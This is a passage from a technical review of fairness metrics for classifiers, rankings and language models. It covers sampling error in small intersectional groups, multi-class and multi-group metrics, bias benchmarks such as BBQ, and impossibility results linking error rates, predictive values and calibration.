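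The claim that the Bayesian intervals are calibrated at any sample size is too strong. When a model rejects 30% of the population, the test reports a disadvantage for a group of ten if the model rejects at least six of its members. That happens by chance about 4.7% of the time, nearly twice the 2.5% that a two-sided test at the 5% level should allow in one direction.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, an audit of 2,592 groups would flag about 130 of them even if the model treated everyone alike. A standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, but this makes real gaps in small groups even harder to detect. Himmelreich and colleagues mostly set the problem aside and treat each person as a member of only one group, which rules out testing "women" and "black women" together.

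### Scores that allow for uncertainty

A test gives a yes-or-no answer, so it can't show which of two models is worse. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns the interval into a score called the "significant excess", which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or 0 if the interval includes zero. In the four-group example, the ordinary interval for white women gives an excess of about 17 points.

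The score handles noise well but has the weakness that Himmelreich and colleagues warn about. With 10 people per group instead of 100, every excess in the example falls to 0, even though the selection rates stay the same. An organisation could therefore improve its score by testing on fewer people. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges that a real disparity in a small group can go undetected, so a score of 0 means only that the data can't establish a gap.

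Groups are often that small in practice. In one experiment with the Adult data, four attributes produced 228 groups averaging about 20 people each in the training set. Equal opportunity uses only people with a positive outcome, which left about five per group. In the German credit data, almost no gap between groups could be distinguished from chance. When the researchers trained a model to reduce those gaps anyway, its prediction error rose to roughly that of a model that gives everyone a 50% probability.

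Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, take two groups' error rates as given and calculate how large a sample an auditor would need to detect the difference. They use this sample size to measure bias, with a smaller required sample indicating greater bias. By their formula, detecting the difference between error rates of 20% and 60% requires a sample of about 24, while detecting the difference between 40% and 45% requires about 1,670.

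This measure can rank models differently than a difference or a ratio does. Among five face-recognition programs, the one with the smallest difference in error rates between Asian women and men (6.8 points) had the second-largest ratio (3.1) and needed the largest sample. The measure doesn't solve the problem of small groups, because it treats estimated error rates as exact. It also compares only two groups at a time.

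### Which surveys discuss sampling error?

Most surveys define their metrics as formulas for a single number. Žliobaitė's is an exception, since it includes a family of statistical tests. Another is *A Survey of Bias in Machine Learning Through the Prism of Statistical Parity* by Besse and colleagues (2022). Ferrara and colleagues credit it with working out how much ratio-based metrics vary from sample to sample, which is needed for a confidence interval. They also cite a survey of uncertainty by Bhatt and colleagues (2021) for evidence that ignoring estimation error causes both false alarms and missed harms.

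Gohar and Cheng recognise that sparse data weaken differential and max-min fairness, and suggest that probabilistic approaches may work better. But none of their six definitions includes an uncertainty interval or a statistical test. A reader who applied them to small groups would get a precise-looking number with no indication of how reliable it is.

### What subgroup statistics cannot capture

Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in the 1980s to describe how systems such as racism and sexism combine, so that the harm to black women is more than the sum of the harms from each. This is a claim about how society produces disadvantage, which a table of selection rates doesn't show, because it records only how often a model selects people from each group.

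Foulds and colleagues try to include the wider claim in their metric. They argue that unfair conditions often create the differences in "merit" or "risk" between groups that many definitions of fairness accept as legitimate reasons for different decisions. A student's grades, for example, may reflect poverty, chronic stress or poor access to health care, and these burdens can be heaviest where disadvantages overlap. Foulds and colleagues cite a survey of 6,450 transgender and gender non-conforming people, in which people of colour, especially black respondents, reported the most serious discrimination.

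They conclude that an intersectional metric should treat gaps between groups as something to correct. They therefore consider multicalibration weaker than differential fairness, because multicalibration takes recorded outcomes as its standard. They accept it where the harm comes from wrong predictions, as in face recognition.

The argument is a good reason to look at selection rates as well as error rates, but it doesn't make differential fairness a measure of structural disadvantage. A university could reach an ε of 0 by removing the obstacles some applicants face, or by choosing students by lottery and leaving the obstacles in place. Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that arguing from structural disadvantage to equal rates also assumes that potential doesn't differ much between groups. They accept that some gaps may have legitimate explanations, such as applicants' choice of department.

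Like a difference in selection rates, ε does not depend on which groups have the higher rates. If the model in the first example selected white women and black men at 60% and the other two groups at 20%, ε would still be 1.10.

Gohar and Cheng report another objection, from Youjin Kong (2022), that researchers who limit the groups to those an algorithm can search efficiently may repeat the gerrymandering they set out to prevent. Němeček and colleagues accept that neglecting small groups is a failing of the technical approach, but see value in checking every group that has enough data. Gohar and Cheng want the people affected to help design the metrics. Those people could also say which intersections matter in a particular setting, and auditing ten well-chosen groups takes far less data than auditing 2,592.

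## Do the surveys reach beyond yes-or-no decisions?

Most of the examples so far, even those with many groups, are yes-or-no decisions. But banks also set credit limits, hospitals sort patients by urgency, and recruitment sites rank applicants. General surveys offer little help with these cases. Benítez-Peña and colleagues restrict their formulas to two outcomes and one sensitive attribute with two values, and write that most definitions "extend naturally" to other settings. The formulas do extend, but an auditor then has to make choices that don't arise with two groups and two outcomes.

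Merging groups avoids these choices but can hide disparities. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on the COMPAS data to give white and non-white defendants similar predictions. The gap between those two groups shrank, but gaps remained between the separate ethnic groups and between men and women. Auditors may have little choice but to merge groups, because most of the fairness software reviewed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) handles only two.

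### Three or more groups

An auditor comparing four groups has to decide how to combine six pairwise gaps, whereas two groups have only one. Suppose three models each select 50% of all applicants, who come from four equally large groups. Figures are in percentage points, except the variance, which is in squared percentage points.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 60, 60, 40, 40 | 56, 56, 56, 32 | 61, 58, 42, 39 |
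| Highest rate minus lowest | 20 | 24 | 22 |
| Average distance from the mean | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Average difference between two groups | 13.3 | 12 | 13.7 |
| Variance | 133 | 144 | 123 |

Model 1 is the fairest when judged by the largest gap, Model 2 when judged by either average, and Model 3 when judged by the variance. Which model comes second depends on which of the two averages is used.

Model 2 does well on the averages because only one group is far from the rest. The more groups there are, the more easily an average can hide such a group. If nineteen groups had the same selection rate and a twentieth was 24 points lower, the average distance from the mean would be only 2.3 points. *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022) therefore proposes three summaries: the average, the maximum and the variance.

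Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, collected nine ways of combining groups and showed that most of them are versions of one formula, the generalized mean of the gaps v₁ to vₙ:

Mₚ = ((1/n) Σᵢ vᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average of the distances, and as p grows it approaches the largest distance. Model 1 has a distance of 10 points in every group, so its result is 10 whatever p is. Model 2 has distances of 6, 6, 6 and 18, which give 9 for p = 1, 10.4 for p = 2 and 18 for the maximum. The choice of p therefore determines which model looks fairer. Han and colleagues also print a weighted version, but it divides by n even though the weights already add to 1. With four equal weights and p = 1, it gives a quarter of the correct average.

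Small samples inflate all of these summaries. For the variance, Lum and colleagues derived the exact amount:

Expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups' rates

If each group has 25 people and everyone has a 50% chance of selection, the sampling variance is 0.5 × 0.5 / 25 = 0.01, or 100 squared percentage points. A model with no real differences between groups would then have an observed variance of about 100, not far below Model 1's 133. Using the variance has the advantage that an auditor can estimate the part due to sampling and subtract it. When Lum and colleagues did this for the Adult census data, with a further correction for resampling, differences that had looked statistically significant no longer were.

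### Three or more outcomes

Suppose a bank either refuses an applicant or offers a small or a large loan.

| | Refused | Small loan | Large loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Group B | 20% | 50% | 30% |

An auditor who counts any loan as a positive outcome will find that both groups have an 80% success rate. Checking each outcome separately gives gaps between the groups of 0, 20 and 20 points. To get a single figure, the auditor then has to combine results across outcomes as well as across groups. Using the largest gap gives 20 points, and using the average gives 13.3.

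Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, use the largest gap across all outcomes and all pairs of groups. They found existing extensions of statistical parity and equalized odds and added versions of conditional statistical parity, predictive parity and overall accuracy. Their equalized odds requires

P(Ŷ = k | Y = j, S = a) = P(Ŷ = k | Y = j, S = b), for all outcomes j and k and all groups a and b

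Equal opportunity does not extend directly to decisions with more than two outcomes, because there is no single positive outcome. Grazioso and colleagues replace it with "diagonal equality", which requires the model to recognise each true class equally often in every group. With two classes, this is the same as equalized odds. With three, it can miss serious differences. Suppose a hospital model recognises 60% of emergencies in both groups, but classifies the rest as urgent in group A and as routine in group B. The model satisfies diagonal equality for emergencies, although the misclassified patients in group B will wait longer.

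A second condition, "off-diagonal equality", compares each kind of mistake separately and would show a gap of 40 points here. If every kind of mistake is equally common in both groups, correct predictions must be too, so the condition is equivalent to equalized odds. The gaps can still differ in size. If a model classifies 80% of emergencies correctly in one group and 60% in the other, and splits its mistakes evenly between the two wrong classes, the equalized odds gap is 20 points but the off-diagonal gap is only 10.

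Grazioso and colleagues tested their metrics on the Adult data and on student dropout records. They compared the results with those from the common shortcut of treating one class as positive and all others as negative. They report that the shortcut understated disparities by up to 0.40 and overstated them by up to 0.16.

These figures exaggerate the problem. For statistical parity, the multi-class value is by definition the largest of the one-against-the-rest gaps in the same predictions. In the Adult data, the gap between the sexes was 0.05 for the class with low income and low education, but 0.32 for the class with low income and high education, which is the multi-class value. An auditor who checked every class and kept the largest gap would have found the same value. The 0.40 figure compares one class in one model with the worst class in a separately trained model. The student figures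 also depend on whether the largest gap is taken before or after averaging. The multi-class value takes the largest gap in each of ten test samples and averages them, and this average is never smaller than the largest of the classes' average gaps.

In the main results, every overstatement above 0.03 concerns accuracy, where the two methods measure different things, so neither result is a distorted version of the other. In the Adult data, the accuracy gap between the sexes was 0.12 for distinguishing high earners from everyone else and 0.04 for choosing the right class out of three. However, the experiments show that an auditor who merges classes only once can miss a large disparity.

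### Predicted amounts and continuous traits

When a model predicts an amount, two groups can have the same average prediction and still be treated differently. Suppose an insurer charges everyone in group A €500, and charges half of group B €200 and the other half €800. Both groups pay €500 on average, but only group B has members who pay €800. Lee and colleagues call equal averages weak demographic parity. Strong demographic parity requires the whole distribution of predictions to be the same in every group.

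A continuous trait such as age has no natural groups. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of customers at four ages:

| Age | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | €900 | €300 | €300 | €900 |

If an auditor splits customers at age 50, both halves pay €600 on average, so the gap is zero. Splitting them into three bands at 30 and 70 gives a gap of €600. The ordinary correlation between age and premium is also zero, because it measures only a steady rise or fall.

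Lee and colleagues instead use distance covariance, which requires no bands. It measures whether pairs of people who differ more in age also tend to differ more, or less, in their premiums. In a whole population, it is zero only if age and premium are independent. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it is about 0.53 for these customers. It also works for several attributes at once, while an earlier measure, the maximum correlation coefficient, had been applied to only one at a time.

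The number does not show who pays more, though, and it does not account for legitimate reasons for a difference, such as accident risk. Lee and colleagues use it mainly as a penalty while training a model. They decide how strong the penalty should be by comparing the groups' distributions of predictions.

### Rankings and recommendations

In a ranking, everyone may appear on the list, but people at the top get more attention. Exposure metrics give each position a weight that represents this attention, commonly 1 / log₂(position + 1). Suppose a recruitment site lists six applicants, with three from group A above three from group B.

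| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | A | A | A | B | B | B |
| Exposure | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

The average exposure is 0.71 for group A and 0.39 for group B, a ratio of 0.55. If attention falls faster, with a weight of 1 / position, the ratio is 0.34. No order of these six people makes the groups' exposure exactly equal. The site could equalize it by showing group B first to half of the employers, so exposure metrics usually add up exposure across many lists.

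Other metrics ignore groups and measure how evenly exposure is spread across all the items. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes several, including the Gini index and the Jain index, which comes from computer networks. For the six applicants, the Gini index is 0.20, where 0 means perfectly even, and the Jain index is 0.86, where 1 means perfectly even. If the site had four more applicants whom it never listed, the Gini index would rise to 0.52, so an auditor has to decide who counts as a candidate for the list.

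These metrics do not account for relevance, meaning how well an item suits the user. A site that ordered applicants at random would score very well on them over many lists. But ranking strictly by relevance can turn a tiny difference in relevance into a large difference in exposure. If the applicants from group A were each rated 0.80 and those from group B 0.79, group A would get almost twice the exposure.

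*Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) reviews more than 160 publications. It separates fairness to the people who receive recommendations from fairness to those who supply the items. A job site may be unfair to its users if it shows some groups mainly lower-paid jobs, and a music service may be unfair to other musicians if it promotes artists who are already popular. The survey also distinguishes static fairness, measured at one moment, from dynamic fairness, which accounts for new users, new items and changing behaviour. General surveys rarely make either distinction.

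Deldjoo and colleagues' main criticism is that most researchers never say why a particular distribution of recommendations would be unfair, or who thinks so. Discrimination in job recommendations is publicly debated, but they found no sign of debate outside computer science about the topics of many other papers, such as whether a service recommends enough niche films. Their survey does not discuss in depth the competing notions of fairness, some of which are incompatible.

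General surveys barely mention exposure. Benítez-Peña and colleagues name it in half a sentence. They also cite a 2025 review by Bernard and Balog, which found that individual fairness is largely unexplored in information retrieval, the field that includes search engines. That finding can be right even though *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* includes many metrics for "individual item fairness", because those metrics measure how evenly exposure is spread, not whether similar items receive similar exposure.

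### Three families of metrics for language models

Surveys of language models use a separate set of metrics. A 2024 survey by Gallegos and colleagues sorted them into three families, by whether they use the model's internal representations, its probabilities or the text it generates. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey from February 2026, divides them similarly. Like Hort and colleagues' scheme for classifiers, this division depends on what information the auditor has. Outsiders often cannot use the first two families, because they may see only the text that a commercial model produces.

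**Representations.** A language model represents each word or sentence as a list of numbers (a vector), and words with related uses tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose "engineer" has an average similarity of 0.5 with male words and 0.3 with female words, and "nurse" has 0.2 and 0.5:

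Engineer: 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2

Nurse: 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3

The difference between the two is 0.5. The full test averages over sets of such words and divides by how much the words vary. *BIPOLAR* (2025) places WEAT and SEAT, a version for whole sentences, in this family.

The CrowS-Pairs benchmark compares the probabilities a model gives to the sentences in each pair, one of which is more stereotypical than the other. If the more stereotypical sentence gets the higher probability in 62 of 100 pairs, the model scores 62%, compared with an ideal of 50%. The score does not show how strong each preference is, so a model could reach 50% by strongly favouring the stereotype in half of the pairs and strongly opposing it in the other half.

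**Generated text.** One metric in *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package, counts words associated with each group. If 100 stories about doctors contain 150 male words and 50 female ones, the shares are 75% and 25%, each 25 points from an even split. The user has to choose the standard for comparison, which could instead be the actual share of women among doctors.

Other text metrics use a second program to rate each reply, for example for toxicity. Suppose a tester collects 25 replies to each of 10 prompts about a group, and four of the prompts each produce one toxic reply. The "toxicity probability", the share of prompts with at least one toxic reply, is 40%. The "toxicity fraction", the share of all replies that are toxic, is 1.6%. To show unequal treatment, the tester must compare either figure with the same figure for another group. The main division in another survey, *Implicit Bias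 in LLMs* (2025), is between metrics based on a single value and those based on a comparison.

### When parity metrics still apply

Statistical parity can be measured only when one outcome of a decision counts as favourable, and equalized odds also requires a correct answer. When a user asks a language model for a story about a nurse, there is no favourable outcome and no correct answer. If an employer uses the same model to choose 50 of 200 applicants for interview, statistical parity applies as it would to any other classifier, and so does equalized odds if someone later finds out who was qualified.

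Multiple-choice tests fall in between. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) contains questions about short descriptions of two people, such as which of them was trying to buy drugs. The correct answer is "unknown" for "ambiguous" questions, where the text gives too little information to choose, and one of the two people for "disambiguated" questions, where it gives enough. These questions have correct answers but no decision that benefits anyone, so a researcher who wants to measure parity must first define which answer is favourable.

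### Do the metrics agree?

In 2021, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues studied hundreds of trained models and found no reliable correlation between a model's internal associations and its behaviour in practice, although researchers often want to use those associations to predict behaviour. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) adds that a model's internal bias score can fall without any change in its behaviour.

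Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers made the comparisons. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) points out that one earlier study measured internal stereotypes with one dataset and method, and stereotypes in the output with another, so a weak correlation could reflect the difference between the datasets.

*Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) also found some evidence that different measures of bias agree. It introduced a measure based on internal representations that correlated with several measures of behaviour. The new measure also correlated with SEAT, at 0.79 in one model and 0.73 in another. But the comparison with SEAT included only occupations for which SEAT had already found significant bias, which may have strengthened the correlation. The comparison was also between occupations within a model, so it doesn't show that the measure can identify the more biased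 of two models.

Measuring the output directly avoids this problem, and *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers generally consider text metrics the most reliable family. However, the program that rates the text may itself be biased, as *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) notes. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) compared probabilities with a newer method that tests whether a model draws stereotyped conclusions from a sentence. The two had a very low correlation, and neither was better in every case.

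Tests of output also disagree with each other. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) applied ten of them to ten recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Eight tests detected gender bias related to occupations. The other two, one of them based on BBQ's ambiguous questions, found almost none, because the models nearly always gave a neutral answer. The eight ranked the models very differently. Their agreement was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the 0.12 that random rankings would average.

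Even the direction of the bias depended on the format. Models tended to follow the usual stereotypes when they wrote freely, but when they had to choose between equally qualified candidates, they mostly favoured women, and they chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions.

Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different things, because agreement stayed low when they added six weaker models. Noise is still a strong alternative explanation, since each test had only 12 to 40 questions and some were unreliable even with the larger set of models. Reliability, which is 1 when two halves of a test rank the models identically, rose only from 0.11 to 0.22 for one test and from 0.04 to 0.13 for another. The experiment with weaker models didn't include the two most reliable tests. Either way, one of these tests alone isn't enough for a buyer to decide which model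 is less biased.

### Intersectional fairness in six language models

*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, April 2026) applies the metrics for intersectional groups to six language models released in 2024 or 2025: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. It uses 2,880 BBQ questions that combine race with socioeconomic status and 5,232 that combine race with gender.

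On ambiguous questions about race and gender, five models correctly answered "unknown" at least 99% of the time, but Llama 3 did so 24% of the time. On those about race and status, the five models were correct 82% to 91% of the time, and Llama 3 was correct 46% of the time.

The disambiguated questions about race and status give the clearest evidence of stereotyping. Every model was 10 to 18 percentage points more accurate when the correct answer matched a stereotype than when it contradicted one. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was right 80% of the time when the facts fitted the stereotype and 67% of the time when they contradicted it.

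Boufaied and colleagues also calculated BBQ's bias score:

Bias score = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that name a person) − 1

The score is 1 if every named answer fits the stereotype and −1 if none does. For ambiguous questions, where naming anyone is wrong, the score is then multiplied by the share of wrong answers. If a model names a person in 10 of 100 ambiguous questions and eight of those answers are stereotyped, the score is 0.6 before this step and 0.06 after it. A model that rarely names anyone will score close to zero even if its few guesses are heavily stereotyped.

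The score for disambiguated questions counts stereotyped answers even when they are correct, so it is meaningful only if the facts contradict the stereotype as often as they confirm it. On race and gender, five models scored between 0.94 and 0.99, which Boufaied and colleagues interpret as a strong tendency to stereotype. But GPT-4o's score of 0.98 means that 99% of its named answers were stereotyped, and it also answered 91% of the questions correctly. Both can be true only if the stereotyped answer was correct for at least nine questions out of ten. A model that answered every question correctly would then also score high. The figures may also contain an error, because each of the six models' published scores is identical to its accuracy on questions where the facts contradict the stereotype.

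The scores on race and status ranged from 0.23 to 0.31. The published accuracies imply that the correct answer matched the stereotype in about 60% of those questions, so even a model that made no mistakes would score about 0.2.

Boufaied and colleagues applied subgroup fairness and differential fairness by defining a favourable answer as one that goes against the stereotype. The favourable answer to "who stole merchandise?" is the person the stereotype does not target, while the favourable answer to "who is wealthy?" is the person it does target. The definition ignores which answer is correct, so accurate answers can produce a gap between groups if the facts in the questions favour some groups more than others.

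Boufaied and colleagues take subgroup fairness values that never exceeded 0.03 as a sign of low disparity, but the metric weights each gap by group size, so a large gap in a small group can also give a low value. The race and gender questions have up to 30 combinations of answers. If all 30 were equally common, a gap of 60 percentage points for one of them would give a value of only 0.02.

Differential fairness, which ignores group size, showed larger differences between groups. On disambiguated questions about race and status, it ranged from 0.36 for Llama 3 to 1.11 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which means that the largest ratio between two groups' rates of favourable answers was about 1.4 for Llama 3 and 3.0 for Gemini. Llama 3 looks the fairest by this metric, but it was the least accurate. In more than half of the tests, the metric had no finite value because at least one group received no favourable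 answers. Adding a small number to every count, as Foulds and colleagues recommend, would have avoided this.

Boufaied and colleagues also asked each model the same 448 questions 20 times. Llama 3 gave its most common answer 73% of the time on average, and the other models did so at least 96% of the time. Repeating the questions revealed mistakes that a single run could easily miss. In one set of 112 ambiguous questions with a negative implication, Llama 3 gave a stereotyped answer to every question at least once, Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 12 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for none. Claude Sonnet 4 did so for five of 112 questions with positive or neutral wording. Gemma 3 was the most consistent model, at 99.7%, but only 88% of its answers were correct.

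## Do the listed metrics conflict with or duplicate one another?

When base rates differ, some fairness metrics can't all be satisfied at once, and some pairs of metrics are so closely related that reporting both adds almost nothing. Most surveys still list metrics side by side, as if an auditor could satisfy each one in turn. Mehrabi and colleagues, for example, give ten definitions of fairness without discussing any conflicts between them, as Alves, Bernier and colleagues (2023) point out in *Survey on Fairness Notions and Related Tensions*.

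### Error rates and predictive values

The best-known conflict comes from counting the same people in two ways. In a group of n people with base rate p, there are n × p × TPR true positives and n × (1 − p) × FPR false positives, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Therefore

FP / TP = (1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR)

The positive predictive value (PPV) is TP / (TP + FP), so it is also true that

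FP / TP = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Setting the two right-hand sides equal and solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain the COMPAS dispute. It holds for any model that makes at least one correct positive prediction in the group. For the screening model, it gives

Group A: 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2

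Group B: 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2

The first factor depends only on the base rate and is four times as large for group A. The false positive rates can match only because the second factor is four times as large for group B, whose predictive value is 50%, compared with 80% for group A. If the employer raises group B's predictive value to 80% and keeps its true positive rate at 80%, group B's false positive rate has to be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. Unqualified applicants from group A are then four times as likely to be selected as those from group B.

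If the base rates differ, two groups can have the same true positive rate, false positive rate and predictive value only when the false positive rate is zero in both. A perfect model meets this condition, but so does one that selects 30 of the 50 qualified applicants in group A, 12 of the 20 in group B, and nobody else. Its true positive rate is 60% and its predictive value is 100% in both groups. Garg and colleagues are wrong that only perfect prediction can satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity when base rates differ. Alves and colleagues list this exception. The model still fails the stricter requirement that rejections be equally reliable, because 71% of the people it rejects in group A are unqualified, compared with 91% in group B.

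In the COMPAS data, Chouldechova found that 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If predictive values and true positive rates were equal across the two groups, this difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. ProPublica's figures give a ratio of 1.9, partly because COMPAS also identified a larger share of reoffenders among black defendants than among white defendants. Some critics wanted a higher cutoff for "high risk", but large gaps in error rates remained at that cutoff too.

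The gaps matter when a high score brings a harsher penalty. Suppose a medium or high score adds two years to a sentence. Chouldechova's formula then gives the average difference in sentence between black and white defendants who don't reoffend as two years multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, this is about five months.

### Which pairs can hold together?

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that any two of independence, separation and sufficiency conflict when base rates differ, unless the score is useless or perfect. Individual metrics often require less than these full conditions, so auditors can combine some metrics, with trade-offs. The examples use two groups of 100 with the screening model's base rates of 50% and 20%.

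| Metrics combined | What the combination requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity and equalized odds | Equal true and false positive rates | Select half of everyone, qualified or not |
| Statistical parity and equal opportunity | Different false positive rates | Select 80% of the qualified in both groups, and 20% (A) and 42.5% (B) of the unqualified |
| Statistical parity and predictive parity | True positive rates in inverse proportion to base rates | Select 32% (A) and 80% (B) of the qualified |
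| Equal opportunity and predictive parity | Different false positive rates | Select 80% of the qualified in both groups, and 20% (A) and 5% (B) of the unqualified |
| Equalized odds and predictive parity | No false positives | Select 60% of the qualified in both groups and nobody else |

Garg and colleagues derive a simple formula for the first pair. If a model satisfies equalized odds, then

Selection gap = (TPR − FPR) × base-rate gap

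For the screening model, this is (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.3 = 0.18, the full gap of 18 points. As long as the error rates stay equal, the employer can shrink the gap only by making the model worse at telling qualified applicants from unqualified ones.

Alves and colleagues cover most of these pairs, but they say separation and sufficiency exclude each other unless base rates are equal, which omits the exception for perfect prediction. They also repeat Makhlouf and colleagues' mistaken proposition that equalized odds guarantees equal accuracy.

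### The same conflict for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if base rates differ between groups, only a perfect score can be both well-calibrated in each group and balanced for both classes.

The reason is that the average of a well-calibrated score equals the base rate. Let m₁ be the average score of qualified applicants and m₀ that of unqualified ones. Balance makes both averages the same in the two groups, so

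Group A: 0.5 × m₁ + 0.5 × m₀ = 0.5

Group B: 0.2 × m₁ + 0.8 × m₀ = 0.2

The only solution is m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, so every qualified applicant scores 1 and every unqualified applicant scores 0. The screening model is balanced, with averages of 0.68 for qualified applicants and 0.32 for unqualified applicants in both groups, so it can't be well-calibrated. Group B's average score is 0.39, almost twice its base rate.

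Conflicts between scores don't always carry over to decisions. Garg and colleagues give an example with 100 people in each of two groups, whose base rates are 56% and 51%:

| Score | Group 1 (of whom positive) | Group 2 (of whom positive) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40 (16) | 40 (16) |
| 0.50 | 20 (10) | 40 (20) |
| 0.75 | 40 (30) | 20 (15) |

The score is calibrated but doesn't satisfy independence, because more people in group 1 score 0.75. Yet a threshold of 0.49 selects 60 people from each group, so the decisions satisfy statistical parity. They still fail predictive parity, because 67% of the people selected from group 1 are true positives, against 58% in group 2. A threshold of 0.55 would select 40 people from group 1 and 20 from group 2, so the decisions would fail statistical parity too. An auditor who reads that two metrics are incompatible therefore has to check whether the proof concerns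 scores or decisions.

### Can a longer list prove fairness?

The main theorem in *The Pokémon Theorem* concerns how many fairness criteria a list contains, not whether they conflict. Many fairness criteria compare averages between groups, such as the share of people the model selected. If the groups' data differ at all, some average will differ between them, no matter how many others match. For example, two groups could have the same average income but a different spread of incomes.

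This is a good reason not to treat a passed checklist as proof of fairness. But the theorem requires the groups' data to be identical in every respect, and the criterion that fails could be one nobody cares about. The remaining difference can also be too small to measure, as it was in the COMPAS data after accounting for the two most informative criteria.

### How much does a tolerance help?

Auditors rarely require exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations that keep false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values all within a given tolerance of equality between groups. They divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and included only combinations that satisfy Chouldechova's identity. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points.

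Bell and colleagues found many workable combinations when they allowed a tolerance of five points and base rates differed by less than 20 points. They describe differences of 10 to 15 points as common. For a given difference, more combinations were workable when base rates were near 50% and when predictive values were high. Fewer are workable for intersectional groups, because their base rates usually differ more than those of the broader groups.

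Bell and colleagues also give a formula for a different set of metrics, with accuracy in place of predictive value. For a tolerance γ and a base-rate gap g, the workable share of all combinations of false positive and false negative rates is

4γ / g − 4γ² / g²

With a tolerance of five points and the screening example's gap of 30 points, the formula gives 56%. However, equal accuracy is much easier to reconcile with equal error rates than equal predictive value is, and the screening model already has equal error rates and equal accuracy. The formula also fails when the base-rate gap is less than twice the tolerance. If the gap equals the tolerance, for example, the formula gives 0%, although every combination would work.

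A trained model may not be able to achieve a workable combination of rates, so Bell and colleagues also used five real datasets with 16 prediction tasks. For each task, a program looked for a set of k people whose selection would keep all three metrics within the tolerance. It found such sets for some values of k. But the program knew the true outcomes, so this shows only that a fair selection exists, and a model that has to predict the outcomes may not find it.

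They expect fair selections to be easier to find when k is small, because a well-calibrated model has a higher predictive value if it selects only the top candidates. A small k can also lower both groups' false positive rates, which narrows the gap between them in percentage points. Suppose the employer has few jobs and selects only 20% of qualified applicants in each group, with a predictive value of 80%. The false positive rates are then 5% for group A and 1.25% for group B. The gap is below four points, but unqualified applicants from group A are still four times as likely to be selected as those from group B. With equal true positive rates and equal predictive values, this ratio depends only on the base rates, so a selection can meet a tolerance set in percentage points and still have a large ratio.

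Kleinberg and colleagues had also proved an approximate version of their theorem: the metrics can be nearly equal across groups only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The results of Bell and colleagues are consistent with this, because a five-point tolerance is large compared with a 10-point gap in base rates.

Adding statistical parity makes the task harder. Matsui Smola and Smola prove a limit that, for yes-or-no decisions, becomes

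Selection gap + larger error-rate gap ≥ base-rate gap × (TPR − FPR)

The screening model is exactly at this limit, since 0.18 + 0 = 0.3 × 0.6. If the employer limited each gap on the left to five percentage points, the true positive rate could exceed the false positive rate by at most 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33 percentage points, compared with 60 now.

In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) present a method that adjusts a trained model's predictions to satisfy statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity as closely as possible at the same time. They report improvements across the definitions with little loss of performance. This result is encouraging for models that start with large gaps on all three, but no adjustment can reduce the gaps below the limit.

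### Group fairness against individual fairness

Benítez-Peña and colleagues argue that group and individual fairness are incompatible under standard definitions. Suppose a finished model's predictions differ between groups, and an engineer changes them as little as possible to make them independent of the sensitive attribute. The adjustment has to use that attribute, so two people with the same original prediction can end up with different ones because they belong to different groups. This violates the Lipschitz condition, which limits how differently a model may treat similar people.

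In the screening example, the employer could equalize selection rates by choosing 18 of the 68 rejected applicants in group B at random. An applicant with a score of 0.2 would then have a 26% chance of selection in group B and no chance in group A.

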